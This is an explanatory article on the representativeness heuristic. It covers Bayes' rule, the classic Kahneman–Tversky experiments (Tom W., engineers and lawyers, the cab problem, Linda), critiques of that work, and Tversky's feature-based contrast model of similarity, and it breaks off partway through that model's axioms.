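# The representativeness heuristic and similarity-based belief updating: axioms, predicted biases and rival rules

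## What is the representativeness heuristic?

The representativeness heuristic is a shortcut for judging probability. Someone using it to judge how likely a shy, orderly man is to be a librarian compares him with a mental picture of a librarian and takes the closeness of the match as the answer. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described it in the early 1970s as one of a small number of heuristics, rules of thumb that replace a hard calculation with an easy assessment. Economists and psychologists have since tried to express it as a formula.

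The idea grew out of a disagreement. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, recounts that Kahneman invited Tversky to give a guest lecture in a graduate course at the Hebrew University in 1968–69. Tversky had studied with Ward Edwards, whose experiments suggested that people revise their beliefs in the right direction but by too little. Kahneman was sceptical, partly because people in everyday life often jump to conclusions from very little data. They met for lunch to discuss how people judge probabilities, and began their collaboration there.

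### Bayes' rule, the standard of comparison

Both men measured human judgement against Bayes' rule, which gives how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. In an invented example, a district has 10 librarians and 200 farmers. A neighbour describes one of these 210 people, picked at random, as shy and tidy. The description fits 8 of the librarians and 20 of the farmers.

| | Description fits | Does not fit | Total |
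|---|---|---|---|
| Librarians | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Farmers | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Total | 28 | 182 | 210 |

The base rate, or prior probability, is the probability of a hypothesis before anyone considers the evidence. For "librarian" it is 10 out of 210, or about 5 per cent. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Here it is 80 per cent for a librarian and 10 per cent for a farmer. The posterior probability is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Of the 28 people who fit the description, 8 are librarians, so the posterior is about 29 per cent and the person is still more likely to be a farmer.

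Bayes' rule is easiest to use in odds. Write P(L|D) for the probability of "librarian" given the description, and F for "farmer". Then

P(L|D) / P(F|D) = [P(D|L) / P(D|F)] × [P(L) / P(F)]

or, in words, posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds. Here the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8 and the prior odds are 10/200, or 1 to 20. Their product is 8 to 20, which matches the count in the table. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability: P(L|D) equals P(D|L) × P(L) / P(D), the same holds for F, and P(D) cancels when one divides the two.

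The odds form separates the evidence from the base rate. If the district had 40 librarians instead of 10, the posterior odds would be four times as high, whatever anyone thought of the description. Benjamin points out that an experimenter can therefore vary the base rate and predict exactly how the odds should change, without knowing how strong participants consider the evidence. Kahneman and Tversky's study of engineers and lawyers relied on this.

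In the table, 80 per cent of librarians fit the description, while 29 per cent of those who fit it are librarians. The question was the probability of A (being a librarian) given B (fitting the description), which is 29 per cent. The 80 per cent figure is the reversed conditional, the probability of B given A. The two probabilities sound alike, and much of the later theory is about people who confuse them.

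### Two statements of the idea

Kahneman and Tversky originally defined the representativeness heuristic in terms of samples. In *Subjective probability* (1972, reprinted 1982), they say that a person who follows it judges the probability of an uncertain event or a sample by how far it is "similar in essential properties to its parent population" (the larger group it comes from) and how far it reflects the salient features of the process that generates it.

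Coin tosses show why the definition needs both parts. HTHTHTHT and HHTHTTTH each contain four heads and four tails, matching the proportion of heads a fair coin produces in the long run. But only HHTHTTTH looks random, because HTHTHTHT alternates too regularly. A fair coin produces each sequence with probability 1 in 256, yet people tend to judge HTHTHTHT less likely, as Benjamin notes from experiments that predate the definition.

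In *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1972), Kahneman and Tversky then extended the idea from samples to predictions about particular people and events. Someone who predicts by representativeness ranks the possible outcomes by how well each represents their impression of the case.

Theorists usually quote the account of the heuristic in Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under uncertainty* (1974). They proposed that when people judge how probable it is that object A belongs to class B, that event A originates from process B, or that process B will generate event A, they typically go by the degree to which A resembles B. In their example, the reader has to guess the occupation of Steve, whom a former neighbour describes as meek and tidy.

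To judge whether Steve is a librarian, people need the probability that he belongs to that class given what they know about him. To judge whether a fair coin will give six heads in a row, they need the probability of that outcome given the process. These conditional probabilities run in opposite directions, yet people use the same impression of resemblance to judge both. *Representativeness and Similarity* (Zhao, 2018) bases its theory on the idea that people asked how likely A is given B instead answer how similar A is to B. In Steve's case, A is the hypothesis that he is a librarian and B is his description.

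Kahneman and Tversky later distinguished judgements *of* representativeness from judgements *by* representativeness. A person makes a judgement of representativeness when deciding whether a sample looks typical of its source, and a judgement by representativeness when using that impression to predict something or state a probability. A rule for updating beliefs is a theory of judgement by representativeness.

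### Why resemblance is often a good guide

Tversky and Kahneman thought heuristics of this kind "quite useful" in general, and compared them with how people judge distance. The more sharply a person sees an object, the closer it seems. This cue is partly valid, since farther objects in any one scene do look less sharp. But because people rely on it, they predictably overestimate distances in poor visibility and underestimate them when the air is very clear.

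Bayes' rule can be used to work out when judging by resemblance gives the right answer. Suppose that the better match is also the hypothesis with the higher likelihood, as it is in the district. If librarians and farmers were equally common, the prior odds would be 1 and the posterior odds would equal the likelihood ratio, so a person who picked the better match would always pick the more probable occupation. Unequal numbers change the answer only if they outweigh the evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 8, "librarian" is the right guess as long as there are fewer than eight farmers for each librarian, but the district has twenty, so "farmer" is more probable there.

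Kahana, Paron and Wachter (2025), in *Associative learning and representativeness*, define the valid part of the heuristic, which they follow earlier work in calling the kernel of truth. Data d and hypothesis h have a kernel of truth if P(h|d) > P(h), that is, if the data make the hypothesis more probable than its base rate. The shy and tidy person meets this condition, since the description raises the probability of "librarian" from 5 to 29 per cent. On their definition, a person uses the heuristic when there is a kernel of truth and the person also judges h more probable than its rival, although it is not. The person is right to raise the probability of h, but ends up with one that is too high.

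### What resemblance leaves out

The most obvious thing the heuristic leaves out is the base rate. If the number of farmers doubles to 400 and a tenth of them are still shy and tidy, the posterior for "librarian" falls from 29 to 17 per cent. The person described still looks just as much like a librarian, so anyone who judges by the match alone gives the same answer in both districts. This is complete base-rate neglect, in which the prior gets no weight, whereas Bayes' rule gives it full weight.

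Judgments based on similarity also ignore sample size. Tversky and Kahneman observed that the similarity between a sample's average and its population's average does not depend on the number of cases in the sample. Seventy per cent heads is equally far from fifty per cent in ten tosses and in a hundred, but a fair coin gives at least seven heads in ten tosses about 17 per cent of the time and at least seventy in a hundred only about four times in 100,000.

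Sample size matters just as much when the sample is the evidence. Suppose an urn holds either two-thirds red balls and one-third white, or the reverse, and someone draws balls from it, putting each one back. Every red ball doubles the odds that the urn is mostly red, and every white ball halves them. The correct odds therefore depend on how many more red balls than white have been drawn, whereas the impression of resemblance depends on the proportion of red.

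The comparison also ignores how reliable the evidence is. If the neighbour in the district is careless and, half the time, calls people shy and tidy whatever they are like, the chance of hearing the description is 90 per cent for a librarian (half of 80 plus half of 100) and 55 per cent for a farmer. The likelihood ratio falls from 8 to about 1.6, and the posterior for "librarian" falls to under 8 per cent, barely above the base rate. The description fits the stereotype as well as before because its wording has not changed.

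Tversky and Kahneman made the same point about forecasts. A very favourable description of a company seems to go with a very high profit, even if such descriptions don't predict profits at all. In that case, the forecaster should predict the same profit for every company. If descriptions predict profits imperfectly, the statistical theory of prediction implies that forecasts should be less extreme than the descriptions. For example, if the correlation between descriptions and profits is 0.3, a company whose description is two standard deviations better than average should get a forecast only 0.6 standard deviations above the average profit. Forecasters who make the forecast as extreme as the description would predict a profit two standard deviations above average.

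The last of these is set inclusion, the fact that a part cannot be more probable than the whole that contains it. Suppose 3 of the 8 librarians who fit the description collect stamps. "A librarian who collects stamps" may well seem more similar to a shy and tidy person than "librarian" does, but it cannot be more probable, because those three are among the eight. Someone who judges by similarity here commits the conjunction fallacy, judging "A and B" more probable than A alone. In Tversky and Kahneman's famous example, A is that the fictional Linda is a bank teller, and B is that she is a feminist. Zhao attributes the error to the extra members of the wider category. Members who have nothing in common with the description make the category less similar to it, but adding members can never make a category less probable.

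This omission differs from the others because it can lead people to judge a part more probable than the whole, and no assignment of probabilities could reproduce such beliefs. People who neglect base rates, sample size or reliability may be wrong, but their beliefs can still be consistent with one another. A theory that only puts a faulty prior or likelihood into Bayes' rule therefore cannot explain judgments that rank a part above the whole.

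### From a description to a rule

The heuristic as described so far is a verbal idea, and critics have said that it is too loose to be a theory. Benjamin reports that the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objected that nobody had specified when such heuristics operate or by what process, so they could be made to fit almost any result after the fact. Kahneman and Tversky recognized the difficulty in 1972, when they wrote that representativeness is "easier to assess than to characterize". They relied on cases in which people plainly agree about which of two events is more representative. That is a fair defence of particular experiments, but it gives no guidance where people disagree or where the comparison is new. Benjamin considers formal modelling the most persuasive reply to the critics.

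An axiomatic treatment is a formal model that specifies which judgements would refute it. An axiom is a condition on judgements that an observer could in principle check. A simple example is transitivity, which requires that a person who finds A more probable than B, and B more probable than C, also finds A more probable than C. Someone who instead finds C more probable than A refutes every theory that ranks events by a single number. A representation theorem proves that judgements obey a list of axioms exactly when a given formula describes them. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2019), in *What are axiomatizations good for?*, describe it as an equivalence between a decision rule, which contains theoretical terms such as "subjective probability", and conditions on data that researchers can presumably observe.

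Noor and Yang (2026) prove a similar theorem for Bayes' rule in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*. They consider a person who ranks bets before and after receiving a signal, and show that the person's posteriors are Bayesian if and only if the rankings satisfy five axioms. One of these, Homogeneity, requires that a signal's rarity alone not affect how much it changes beliefs. A description that fits 8 per cent of librarians and 1 per cent of farmers should change beliefs as much as one that fits 80 per cent of librarians and 10 per cent of farmers, because the likelihood ratio is 8 in both cases.

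People who suspect the neighbour of carelessness will violate this axiom. Their likelihood ratio is about 1.6 for the common description and less than 1.1 for the rare one, because a rare description is more likely to result from carelessness. Noor and Yang show that a person who violates only Homogeneity still updates by Bayes' rule but does not fully trust the source. By checking which axiom fails, researchers can thus learn which part of a theory to give up.

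Gilboa and colleagues stress that axioms do not change a theory's content, since any data that refute the formula also refute the axioms, and vice versa. They also expect axioms to be more compelling for models of rational behaviour than for models of a specific irrationality. A rule that replaces probability with similarity is a model of the second kind, so its axioms have little normative appeal. Their more modest use here is to answer the main complaint against the verbal theory, its vagueness, with a list of conditions that can be checked.

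The verbal theory leaves much unspecified. Resemblance can rank Steve as more like a librarian than a farmer, but it doesn't give numerical probabilities. The theory also doesn't specify how much weight people give to base rates they know. Kahana and colleagues caution that the numbers people report need not obey the laws of probability. If people answer a question about probability as if it were about similarity, the theory doesn't say what rule their probabilities follow.

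## Which errors did the experiments find, and are they really errors?

If people predict by resemblance, they should rank outcomes in the same order by probability as by similarity, even when base rates favour a different order. Kahneman and Tversky published a test of this in 1973, using a fictitious graduate student, Tom W. A short sketch described him as intelligent but not creative, fond of order and tidy systems, prone to corny puns, and lacking much sympathy for other people.

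Three groups considered the same nine fields of graduate study. The first group, 69 people, estimated the percentage of first-year graduate students in the United States who were in each field, without seeing the sketch of Tom W. Their estimates gave the base rates. The second group, 65 people, read the sketch and ranked the fields by how similar Tom W. was to a typical student in each. The third group, 114 psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom W. was to be studying them. They were also told that a psychologist had written the sketch when Tom was in high school, using projective tests, which ask people to interpret ambiguous material such as inkblots.

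Five of the nine fields show the pattern (rank 1 is the most similar or most likely):

| Field | Estimated share of students | Mean rank by similarity | Mean rank by likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 7% | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| Engineering | 9% | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Library science | 3% | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Humanities and education | 20% | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Social science and social work | 17% | 8.2 | 8.0 |

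Across all nine fields, judged likelihood had a correlation of 0.97 with similarity and −0.65 with the estimated base rate. More than 95 per cent of the psychology students thought Tom W. more likely to be in computer science than in humanities or education, although the first group's base-rate estimates implied odds of about 3 to 1 in favour of humanities or education.

A sketch could overcome those odds if it fitted computer scientists more than three times as often as students of humanities or education. But the psychology students considered such sketches weak evidence. Their median estimate was that people using projective tests would pick the right field 23 per cent of the time. By the first group's figures, always guessing humanities or education would be right 20 per cent of the time.

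Gigerenzer, a persistent critic of this research, objected that nothing told the students that Tom W. was a random draw from all graduate students. If someone had picked him for being unusual, the base rates would not apply to him. Kahneman and Tversky (1996), in *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, answered that their original article contained a larger study without this flaw. In that study, participants read five sketches of schoolboys and learned that the researchers had selected them at random. For every sketch, the correlation between likelihood and similarity was at least 0.88.

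The larger study also varied how far participants could trust the sketches. The experimenters told one group that students like themselves predicted correctly in about 55 per cent of such cases, and told another group that the figure was about 27 per cent. The second group was less confident, giving its first choices an average probability of 0.56, compared with 0.70 in the first group. Yet its rankings were hardly any closer to the base rates, with an average correlation of 0.16 compared with 0.13. Participants knew the base rates and could use them. When the experimenters asked about a student called Don without describing him, the correlation with the base rates was 0.74.

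### Engineers, lawyers and a man called Dick

In the Tom W. study, people had to supply the base rates from memory. Kahneman and Tversky next stated the base rates. They told 85 people that psychologists had written descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Both groups read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the hundred, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One described Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who liked carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

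Because only the base rate differs between the groups, the posterior odds should differ by the ratio of the prior odds, (70/30) ÷ (30/70), or about 5.4, whatever Jack's hobbies suggest. If the group with few engineers gives a man a 50 per cent chance of being one, the other group should give him 84 per cent. The averages over the descriptions were 50 and 55 per cent. The difference was statistically significant, so the base rate had an effect, but a very small one.

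One description, of a man called Dick, fitted engineers and lawyers equally well. He was 30, married with no children, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. The right answer was therefore the base rate, 30 or 70 per cent depending on the group, but the median answer in both groups was 50. The same people correctly answered 30 and 70 when asked about a man drawn at random, with no description.

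Dick's case illustrates the dilution effect, the weakening of a judgement when irrelevant information is added to the evidence. People who would have said 70 per cent on the base rate alone said 50 per cent after reading an uninformative description. Judgement by resemblance explains the answer of 50 per cent, because Dick resembles an engineer as much as he resembles a lawyer. Richard Nisbett, Henry Zukier and Robert Lemley named the effect in 1981 and found that irrelevant details also made people's predictions from informative details less extreme.

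Later experimenters got people to use base rates more by presenting the base rate after the description, varying it from one trial to the next, or encouraging participants to think like statisticians. Gigerenzer claimed that base-rate neglect disappears if participants draw the descriptions from an urn themselves. Kahneman and Tversky replied that in Gigerenzer's own experiment the answers for all six informative descriptions still departed from Bayes' rule in the direction resemblance predicts, by 6.6 to 15.5 per cent.

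Kahneman and Tversky also cited an experiment by Mark Gluck and Gordon Bower in which people learned the frequencies from experience. Over 250 trials, participants guessed which of two diseases a patient had and then learned the answer. One disease was three times as common as the other, but when participants later estimated how often patients with each symptom had the rare disease, they answered as if the two diseases were equally common. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people generally underweight stated base rates but do not ignore them. This conclusion is weaker than their 1973 one, and the later evidence supports it better.

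### The cab problem

Tversky and Kahneman discussed the cab problem in a 1982 chapter. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In that city, 85 per cent of cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and a court finds that this witness names each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time in similar conditions. How probable is it that the cab was blue?

Out of 100 cabs, 15 are blue, and the witness would call 12 of them blue. The other 85 are green, and the witness would wrongly call 17 of them blue. So 12 of the 29 cabs that the witness would call blue are blue, a probability of 0.41. The median answer was 0.80.

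Two different mistakes lead to an answer of 0.80 in the cab problem. Someone who ignores the base rate starts from even odds, multiplies by the likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4, and gets odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.80. Someone who reports the reversed conditional, the probability that the witness says "blue" if the cab is blue, also answers 0.80. Because the witness is equally accurate for both colours, the experiment cannot distinguish these errors.

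Gigerenzer (1996), in *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, objected to the idea that the problem has a single correct answer. He cited Michael Birnbaum's work, which considers how an eyewitness might behave. A witness who knows that most cabs are green, and wants to make as few mistakes as possible, will need a clearer view before saying "blue", so the accuracy that the court measured might not hold on the street. The answer rises to about 0.71 in a standard model of such a witness, if the court tested the witness with equal numbers of blue and green cabs.

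The objection is partly right. The figure 0.41 follows from Bayes' rule only if the witness's error rates stay fixed, which a reader might reasonably doubt. But it is much less plausible that participants reached 0.80 by reasoning about how those rates might change, since the problem itself gave them that number. The engineer-lawyer experiment is better evidence because its prediction requires no assumption about how informative the personality descriptions are.

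### Linda

Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested whether people respect set inclusion when a subset seems to fit a description better than the whole set does. They described Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. As a philosophy student, she had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and had joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. Participants ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement".

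Ranking the second statement above the first is the conjunction fallacy. Among undergraduates with no training in statistics, 89 per cent committed it, as did 85 per cent of a group of doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced courses in probability and statistics. Tversky and Kahneman had expected people to notice the problem once they saw both statements in one list. They then cut the list to these two statements, and 85 per cent of 142 students still chose the conjunction.

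The sketch of Linda produces the error. When Tversky and Kahneman left it out and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the conjunction as less likely than either of its parts. Experts made the error too. Practising physicians ranked how likely a patient with a blood clot in the lung was to have various symptoms. In this and similar problems, an average of 91 per cent ranked a typical symptom together with a rare one as more likely than the rare one alone.

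Perhaps people took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist", since the other option mentioned feminism, in which case their answer would break no rule. When Tversky and Kahneman tried the wording "a bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement", the error rate fell to 57 per cent. They also asked the physicians directly how they had read the question, and 60 of 62 said they had taken a symptom to be one of those the patient had, not the only one.

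Some of the errors in the Linda problem come from participants reading "bank teller" as "bank teller who is not a feminist". In an experiment by Don Dulany and Denis Hilton, 52 per cent of participants ranked the conjunction above "bank teller", but only half of these also said they had understood "bank teller" to include feminist bank tellers. So 26 per cent of participants made the error on their own reading of the words. However, Lu (2015), in *The Conjunction and Disjunction Fallacies*, cites work by Rodrigo Moro in which the error stayed common even when the list also contained "bank teller and not a feminist", which should have made the intended meaning clear.

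Tversky and Kahneman also considered whether people had answered the reversed question, judging how probable Linda's description would be if she were a feminist bank teller. That probability can be higher than the probability of the description if she is a bank teller, so people's ranking would be correct for that question. They found this explanation somewhat plausible for Linda but thought it could not account for all their results. In 1980 they had asked 93 people to suppose that the tennis champion Björn Borg reached the next Wimbledon final. Seventy-two per cent thought he was more likely to lose the first set but win the match than to lose the first set. Tversky and Kahneman argued that the reversed question makes no sense here, because it would ask how probable it is that Borg reaches the final given the result of that final.

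### What "probable" means

Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, traced the ambiguity to the word "probable", which, like the German *wahrscheinlich*, can mean "plausible" or "believable" in ordinary use. They relied on Paul Grice's principle that listeners expect what a speaker says to be relevant. Applying the mathematical rule doesn't require the sketch of Linda, so participants who assume that the experimenter included it for a reason will look for a meaning of "probable" that makes it useful.

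To test this, they gave 18 students in Munich the Linda problem and then asked them to explain "probability" to an imaginary person with poor German. Fifteen had ranked the conjunction above "bank teller". Only seven of the group's 39 explanations were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had made the error gave no mathematical explanation.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The students explained the word after they had answered, so some may have been describing what they had just done. Their most common explanation, "possibility", doesn't justify the ranking, because it is at least as possible that Linda is a bank teller as that she is a feminist bank teller.

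Hertwig and Gigerenzer's second study is more persuasive. If people read "probable" as a question about fit because nothing else makes the sketch relevant, then answering a question about fit first should make them more likely to read "probable" mathematically. They first asked some participants how typical Linda was of each category. This reduced errors in the probability ranking from 88 to 59 per cent, and from 82 to 27 per cent among people who were thinking aloud. Hertwig and Gigerenzer could not explain why thinking aloud made the effect so much larger.

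### Counting people

The error shrinks most when people estimate numbers of cases, as Tversky and Kahneman themselves found. They asked people what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Sixty-five per cent gave a higher figure for the second question. When asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, 25 per cent made this error. The rate fell to 11 per cent among people who also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55.

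Hertwig and Gigerenzer got similar results for Linda. They described 200 women who shared her features and asked how many were bank tellers and how many were feminist bank tellers. In one study none of 20 participants made the error, and in another 3 of 23 did. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation was that counts help people picture one group inside another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought that the word "frequency" simply has fewer meanings than "probability", and designed a test to decide between the two explanations:

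| Version of the Linda problem | Share making the error |
|---|---|
| Frequency question, 200 women described | 13% |
| Frequency question, one woman described, size of group given | 20% |
| Frequency question, one woman described, no size given | 16% |
| Probability question, Linda drawn from 200 women described | 67% |

Mentioning a group of definite size made little difference, while asking for a probability made a large one. This counts against the view that an explicit number of cases helps. People who answer frequency questions might still use resemblance and then correct themselves when they see that one number has to be smaller than the other, so the result does not show that they have stopped using it.

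Kahneman and Tversky tested this possibility in 1996. They asked Stanford students how many of 1,000 women who fitted Linda's description belonged to certain categories. Of those who estimated both bank tellers and feminist bank tellers, 64 per cent respected the conjunction rule. But two other groups each saw only one of the two categories. Although the question was still about frequencies, their median answer was in the range 13 to 20 for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers, who are a subset of bank tellers.

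Gigerenzer did not accept results of this kind as violations, because no single person had contradicted themselves. Kahneman and Tversky compared this to saying that a clinical trial cannot show one drug to be better than another because no patient took both. They had assigned people to groups at random, so the result does show that students would tend to give inconsistent answers to the two questions if they met them separately. It also rules out the idea that the error exists only because "probable" is ambiguous. When separate groups judge probabilities, Hertwig and Gigerenzer can reply that nothing in the problem suggests a mathematical reading, but that reply does not work for groups who are counting women.

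### Does the rule apply to a single person?

Gigerenzer also argued, in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), that most of these so-called errors do not violate probability theory. Frequentist statisticians define a probability as a relative frequency in a long series of similar events. In their view, it makes no sense to speak of the probability that Linda, one particular woman, is a bank teller, so an answer about her cannot break the laws of probability.

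Kahneman and Tversky replied that hardly anyone talks this way. People find it meaningful to say that a particular man is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and would call the opposite statement a mistake. The conjunction rule doesn't even require a number, because it rests on the logical fact that A is true whenever "A and B" is true.

Vranas, in *Gigerenzer's normative critique of Kahneman and Tversky*, finds Gigerenzer's position less extreme than Kahneman and Tversky claimed. On his reading, Gigerenzer accepts that there may be standards for judging single cases but objects that researchers took them for granted. This objection is fair for the cab problem, where the standard depends on assumptions, but it has less force against the conjunction rule once a person has understood both statements as intended.

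### Putting money on it

Asking people to bet avoids the word "probable" and gives them a reason to care about the answer. Tversky and Kahneman asked 60 students which statement about Linda they would bet on if they could win $10. Fifty-six per cent chose the conjunction, a majority but far fewer than the 85 per cent or more who called it more probable. Hertwig and Gigerenzer took the drop as support for their view.

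That version involved no real money, but in another some participants played for it. Tversky and Kahneman described a die with four green faces and two red ones, which would be rolled 20 times. Participants chose a sequence and would win $25 if it appeared on successive rolls. Two of the options were RGRRR and GRGRRR. The second contains the first, so whenever the second appears, the first does too. But the second has a larger share of green, so it looks more like the die. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65 per cent chose the second, about the same as among those who only imagined the bet.

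Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite Ranald Macdonald's doubt about this result. Participants may have thought they were betting on the numbers of reds and greens, in any order. Six rolls give two greens and four reds about 8 per cent of the time, while five rolls give one green and four reds about 4 per cent of the time, so the popular choice is the better bet on this reading. Tversky and Kahneman had also tried RGRRRG, which begins with the entire shorter sequence, and 63 per cent preferred it. But that sequence also has two greens and four reds, so this variation does not rule out Macdonald's explanation.

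The newest bets concern the 2024 US presidential election. In *Political Identity and Conjunction Fallacy*, Miao, Yang and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,148 Americans before the vote. Some bets paid $5 if a given candidate won, some if another event happened in the following year (such as a fall in unemployment), and some only if both happened. The researchers inferred how much participants valued each bet from their choices between it and various sure amounts. They counted a violation when someone valued the joint bet clearly above one of the single bets.

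Some combinations matched a partisan's view of the world. For a Democrat, these were a Harris victory with a better economy and a Trump victory with a worse one. When the combinations included a win for the participant's own party, 44 per cent valued the matching one too highly, compared with 33 per cent for the one that didn't match. When they included a win for the other party, the figures were 42 and 32 per cent. When the second event was neutral, such as whether the unemployment figure would be odd or even, the error rates for the two combinations did not differ.

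Careless choices can produce violations in any combination, so the gap of about ten points is more informative than the overall rates. Even the gap doesn't reflect beliefs alone, since people may like holding a bet on a good outcome for their own side, whatever they think its chances are. Miao and colleagues also asked for probabilities, without paying for accuracy, and found the same pattern. But when they allowed for errors in these stated beliefs, the gap in the bets shrank only from 11 points to 8 and from 10 points to 6. They attribute the rest partly to preferences. The bets show that the conjunction error can affect choices with money at stake, but they don't measure how much of the error comes from judging by resemblance.

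### Danielle and the disjunction fallacy

In 1993, Maya Bar-Hillel and Efrat Neter described Danielle as a sensitive, introspective woman who had secretly written poetry at school, and asked people what she was studying. People tended to rank literature as more likely than humanities, although anyone who studies literature is studying one of the humanities. Judging a category less probable than one of its own subcategories is called the disjunction fallacy. Misunderstanding "and" might explain the error with "feminist bank teller", but it can't explain this one because "literature" doesn't involve an "and".

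Another of their problems was about Dorit, who writes home from an English-speaking country with a modern Western society and free-roaming wildlife. According to Hertwig and Gigerenzer, most participants violated the rule when they ranked places such as South Africa and Africa by probability and when they chose what to bet on. In two of the three studies, betting improved the answers only slightly.

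Hertwig and Gigerenzer explain the Dorit result by the level of detail the question seems to require, since Dorit writes from a country and Africa is not one. Neither Holland nor Europe fits the letter, so on Bar-Hillel and Neter's own account of representativeness people should prefer the larger category, Europe. Yet 43 per cent ranked Holland above Europe when judging probability, and 37 per cent did so when betting, which supports Hertwig and Gigerenzer's explanation. People may similarly prefer "literature" to "humanities" because it is the more natural answer to what someone studies. Lu notes that researchers have studied the disjunction fallacy much less than the conjunction fallacy, so the case for it is less secure.

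### Is the heuristic too vague to test?

Another complaint is that the heuristic is vague enough to fit almost any result. Gigerenzer gave the example of base rates. Researchers cite representativeness when people give base rates too little weight, but when people give them too much, researchers can cite a different heuristic, anchoring, and say that people started from the base rate and adjusted too little.

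Kahneman and Tversky answered that representativeness needs no definition in advance because researchers can measure it. One group ranks outcomes by resemblance and another ranks them by probability, and the theory fails if the two rankings differ. The correlation between the rankings was 0.97 for Tom W., 0.98 for Linda (some later accounts give 0.99), and above 0.95 in all five medical problems. In 2002 Kahneman and Shane Frederick used such correlations to argue that people answer an easy question in place of a hard one, often without noticing.

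The reply works for these problems, because one group's ranking can't be adjusted afterwards to fit another group's answers. The correlations do make the theory look slightly better than it is, because they compare group averages, in which differences between individuals cancel out. They also don't answer much of Gigerenzer's complaint, since a ranking by resemblance doesn't predict when people will notice that one category contains another.

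### Which findings survive

The close match between rankings by similarity and by probability has held up best. None of the objections disproves it, but some people may have thought they were being asked about fit rather than probability. People also underweight base rates across many designs, though less strongly than Kahneman and Tversky first reported. The size of the effect depends on how experimenters present the numbers, and the 50 per cent estimate for Dick shows how large it can be.

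The conjunction error is well supported among people who judge the two categories separately, even when they are estimating numbers of women. Among people who see both categories at once, how many make the error depends heavily on the wording, from about nine in ten to none. The famous 85 per cent is therefore a poor measure of how often people believe that a part is more probable than the whole. Wording may also contribute to the disjunction fallacy, and the studies of Danielle and Dorit cannot rule this out.

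## How can similarity be measured?

Kahneman and Tversky measured similarity by asking people to rank resemblance, but this method cannot predict rankings that people have not yet given. Predicting them requires a theory of what makes one pair of things more similar than another, and Tversky (1977) proposed one in *Features of Similarity*.

### Similarity as distance

Most theorists before Tversky treated objects as points on a map and similarity as closeness. All distances meet three conditions: every point is at distance zero from itself, the distance from a to b equals the distance from b to a, and a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route.

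Tversky doubted that similarity satisfies any of the three axioms of distance: minimality, symmetry and the triangle inequality. If similarity were closeness, every object would be equally similar to itself, yet people recognise some pairs of identical stimuli as "the same" more often than others. Closeness is also symmetric, but people say that an ellipse is like a circle, not that a circle is like an ellipse. Against the triangle inequality, Tversky noted that Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are neighbours, and Cuba was similar to Russia in its politics, but Jamaica and Russia were not similar at all. This last example is only suggestive, since it doesn't show how large any of the distances are. Tversky relied most on the failure of symmetry.

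### Common and distinctive features

In Tversky's theory an object is a set of features, such as parts, colours or abstract qualities. Write A for the features of object a, and B for those of object b. Similarity rises with the features they share and falls with the features that only one of them has. The contrast model expresses this as a weighted difference:

S(A,B) = θf(A∩B) − αf(A\B) − βf(B\A)

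Here A∩B contains the common features, A\B those that only a has, and B\A those that only b has. The function f measures how salient a set of features is, and θ, α and β are weights of zero or more. (Zhao's rule for updating beliefs also has a weight called α, but it is a different quantity.)

Tversky also proposed a ratio model, which keeps similarity between 0 and 1:

S(A,B) = f(A∩B) / [f(A∩B) + αf(A\B) + βf(B\A)]

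Block letters are a simple example if each straight line counts as one feature. E has four lines, F has three of them, and I has only the upright. Suppose that f counts lines and that θ = 1, α = 1 and β = 0.5.

| Comparison | Common lines | Only in first | Only in second | Contrast model | Ratio model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F to E | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.86 |
| E to F | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
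| I to F | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0.50 |
| I to E | 1 | 0 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.40 |
| E to E | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| I to I | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Both models make I more similar to F than to E, because F has fewer lines that I lacks.

Real objects do not come with a list of features. According to *On the similarity of features*, a critique of the model, people identify features by judging what resembles what, so features cannot be defined in advance and then used to explain similarity. Tversky responded to this in practice by having 40 students list features of 12 vehicles and another 48 rate how similar the vehicles were. Simple counts of common and distinctive features correlated at 0.72 with the ratings, and the correlation rose to 0.87 when Tversky also took into account how many students had listed each feature. The lists therefore predicted the judgements of people who had not written them, even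 if the critique is right about where features come from.

### The axioms behind the contrast model

Tversky derived the contrast model from five axioms about how people rank pairs by similarity. The first, matching, requires that similarity depend only on the features two objects share and the features distinctive to each. Monotonicity requires that adding shared features or removing distinctive ones make a pair more similar.

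The main assumption, independence, is that the combined effect of any two of the three components does not depend on the third. Suppose the faces in one pair both have round profiles and only the first smiles, while the faces in another pair both have sharp profiles and only the first frowns. If people find the round-faced pair more similar when the second face in each pair has straight eyebrows, they must also find that pair more similar when the second face in each has curved eyebrows.

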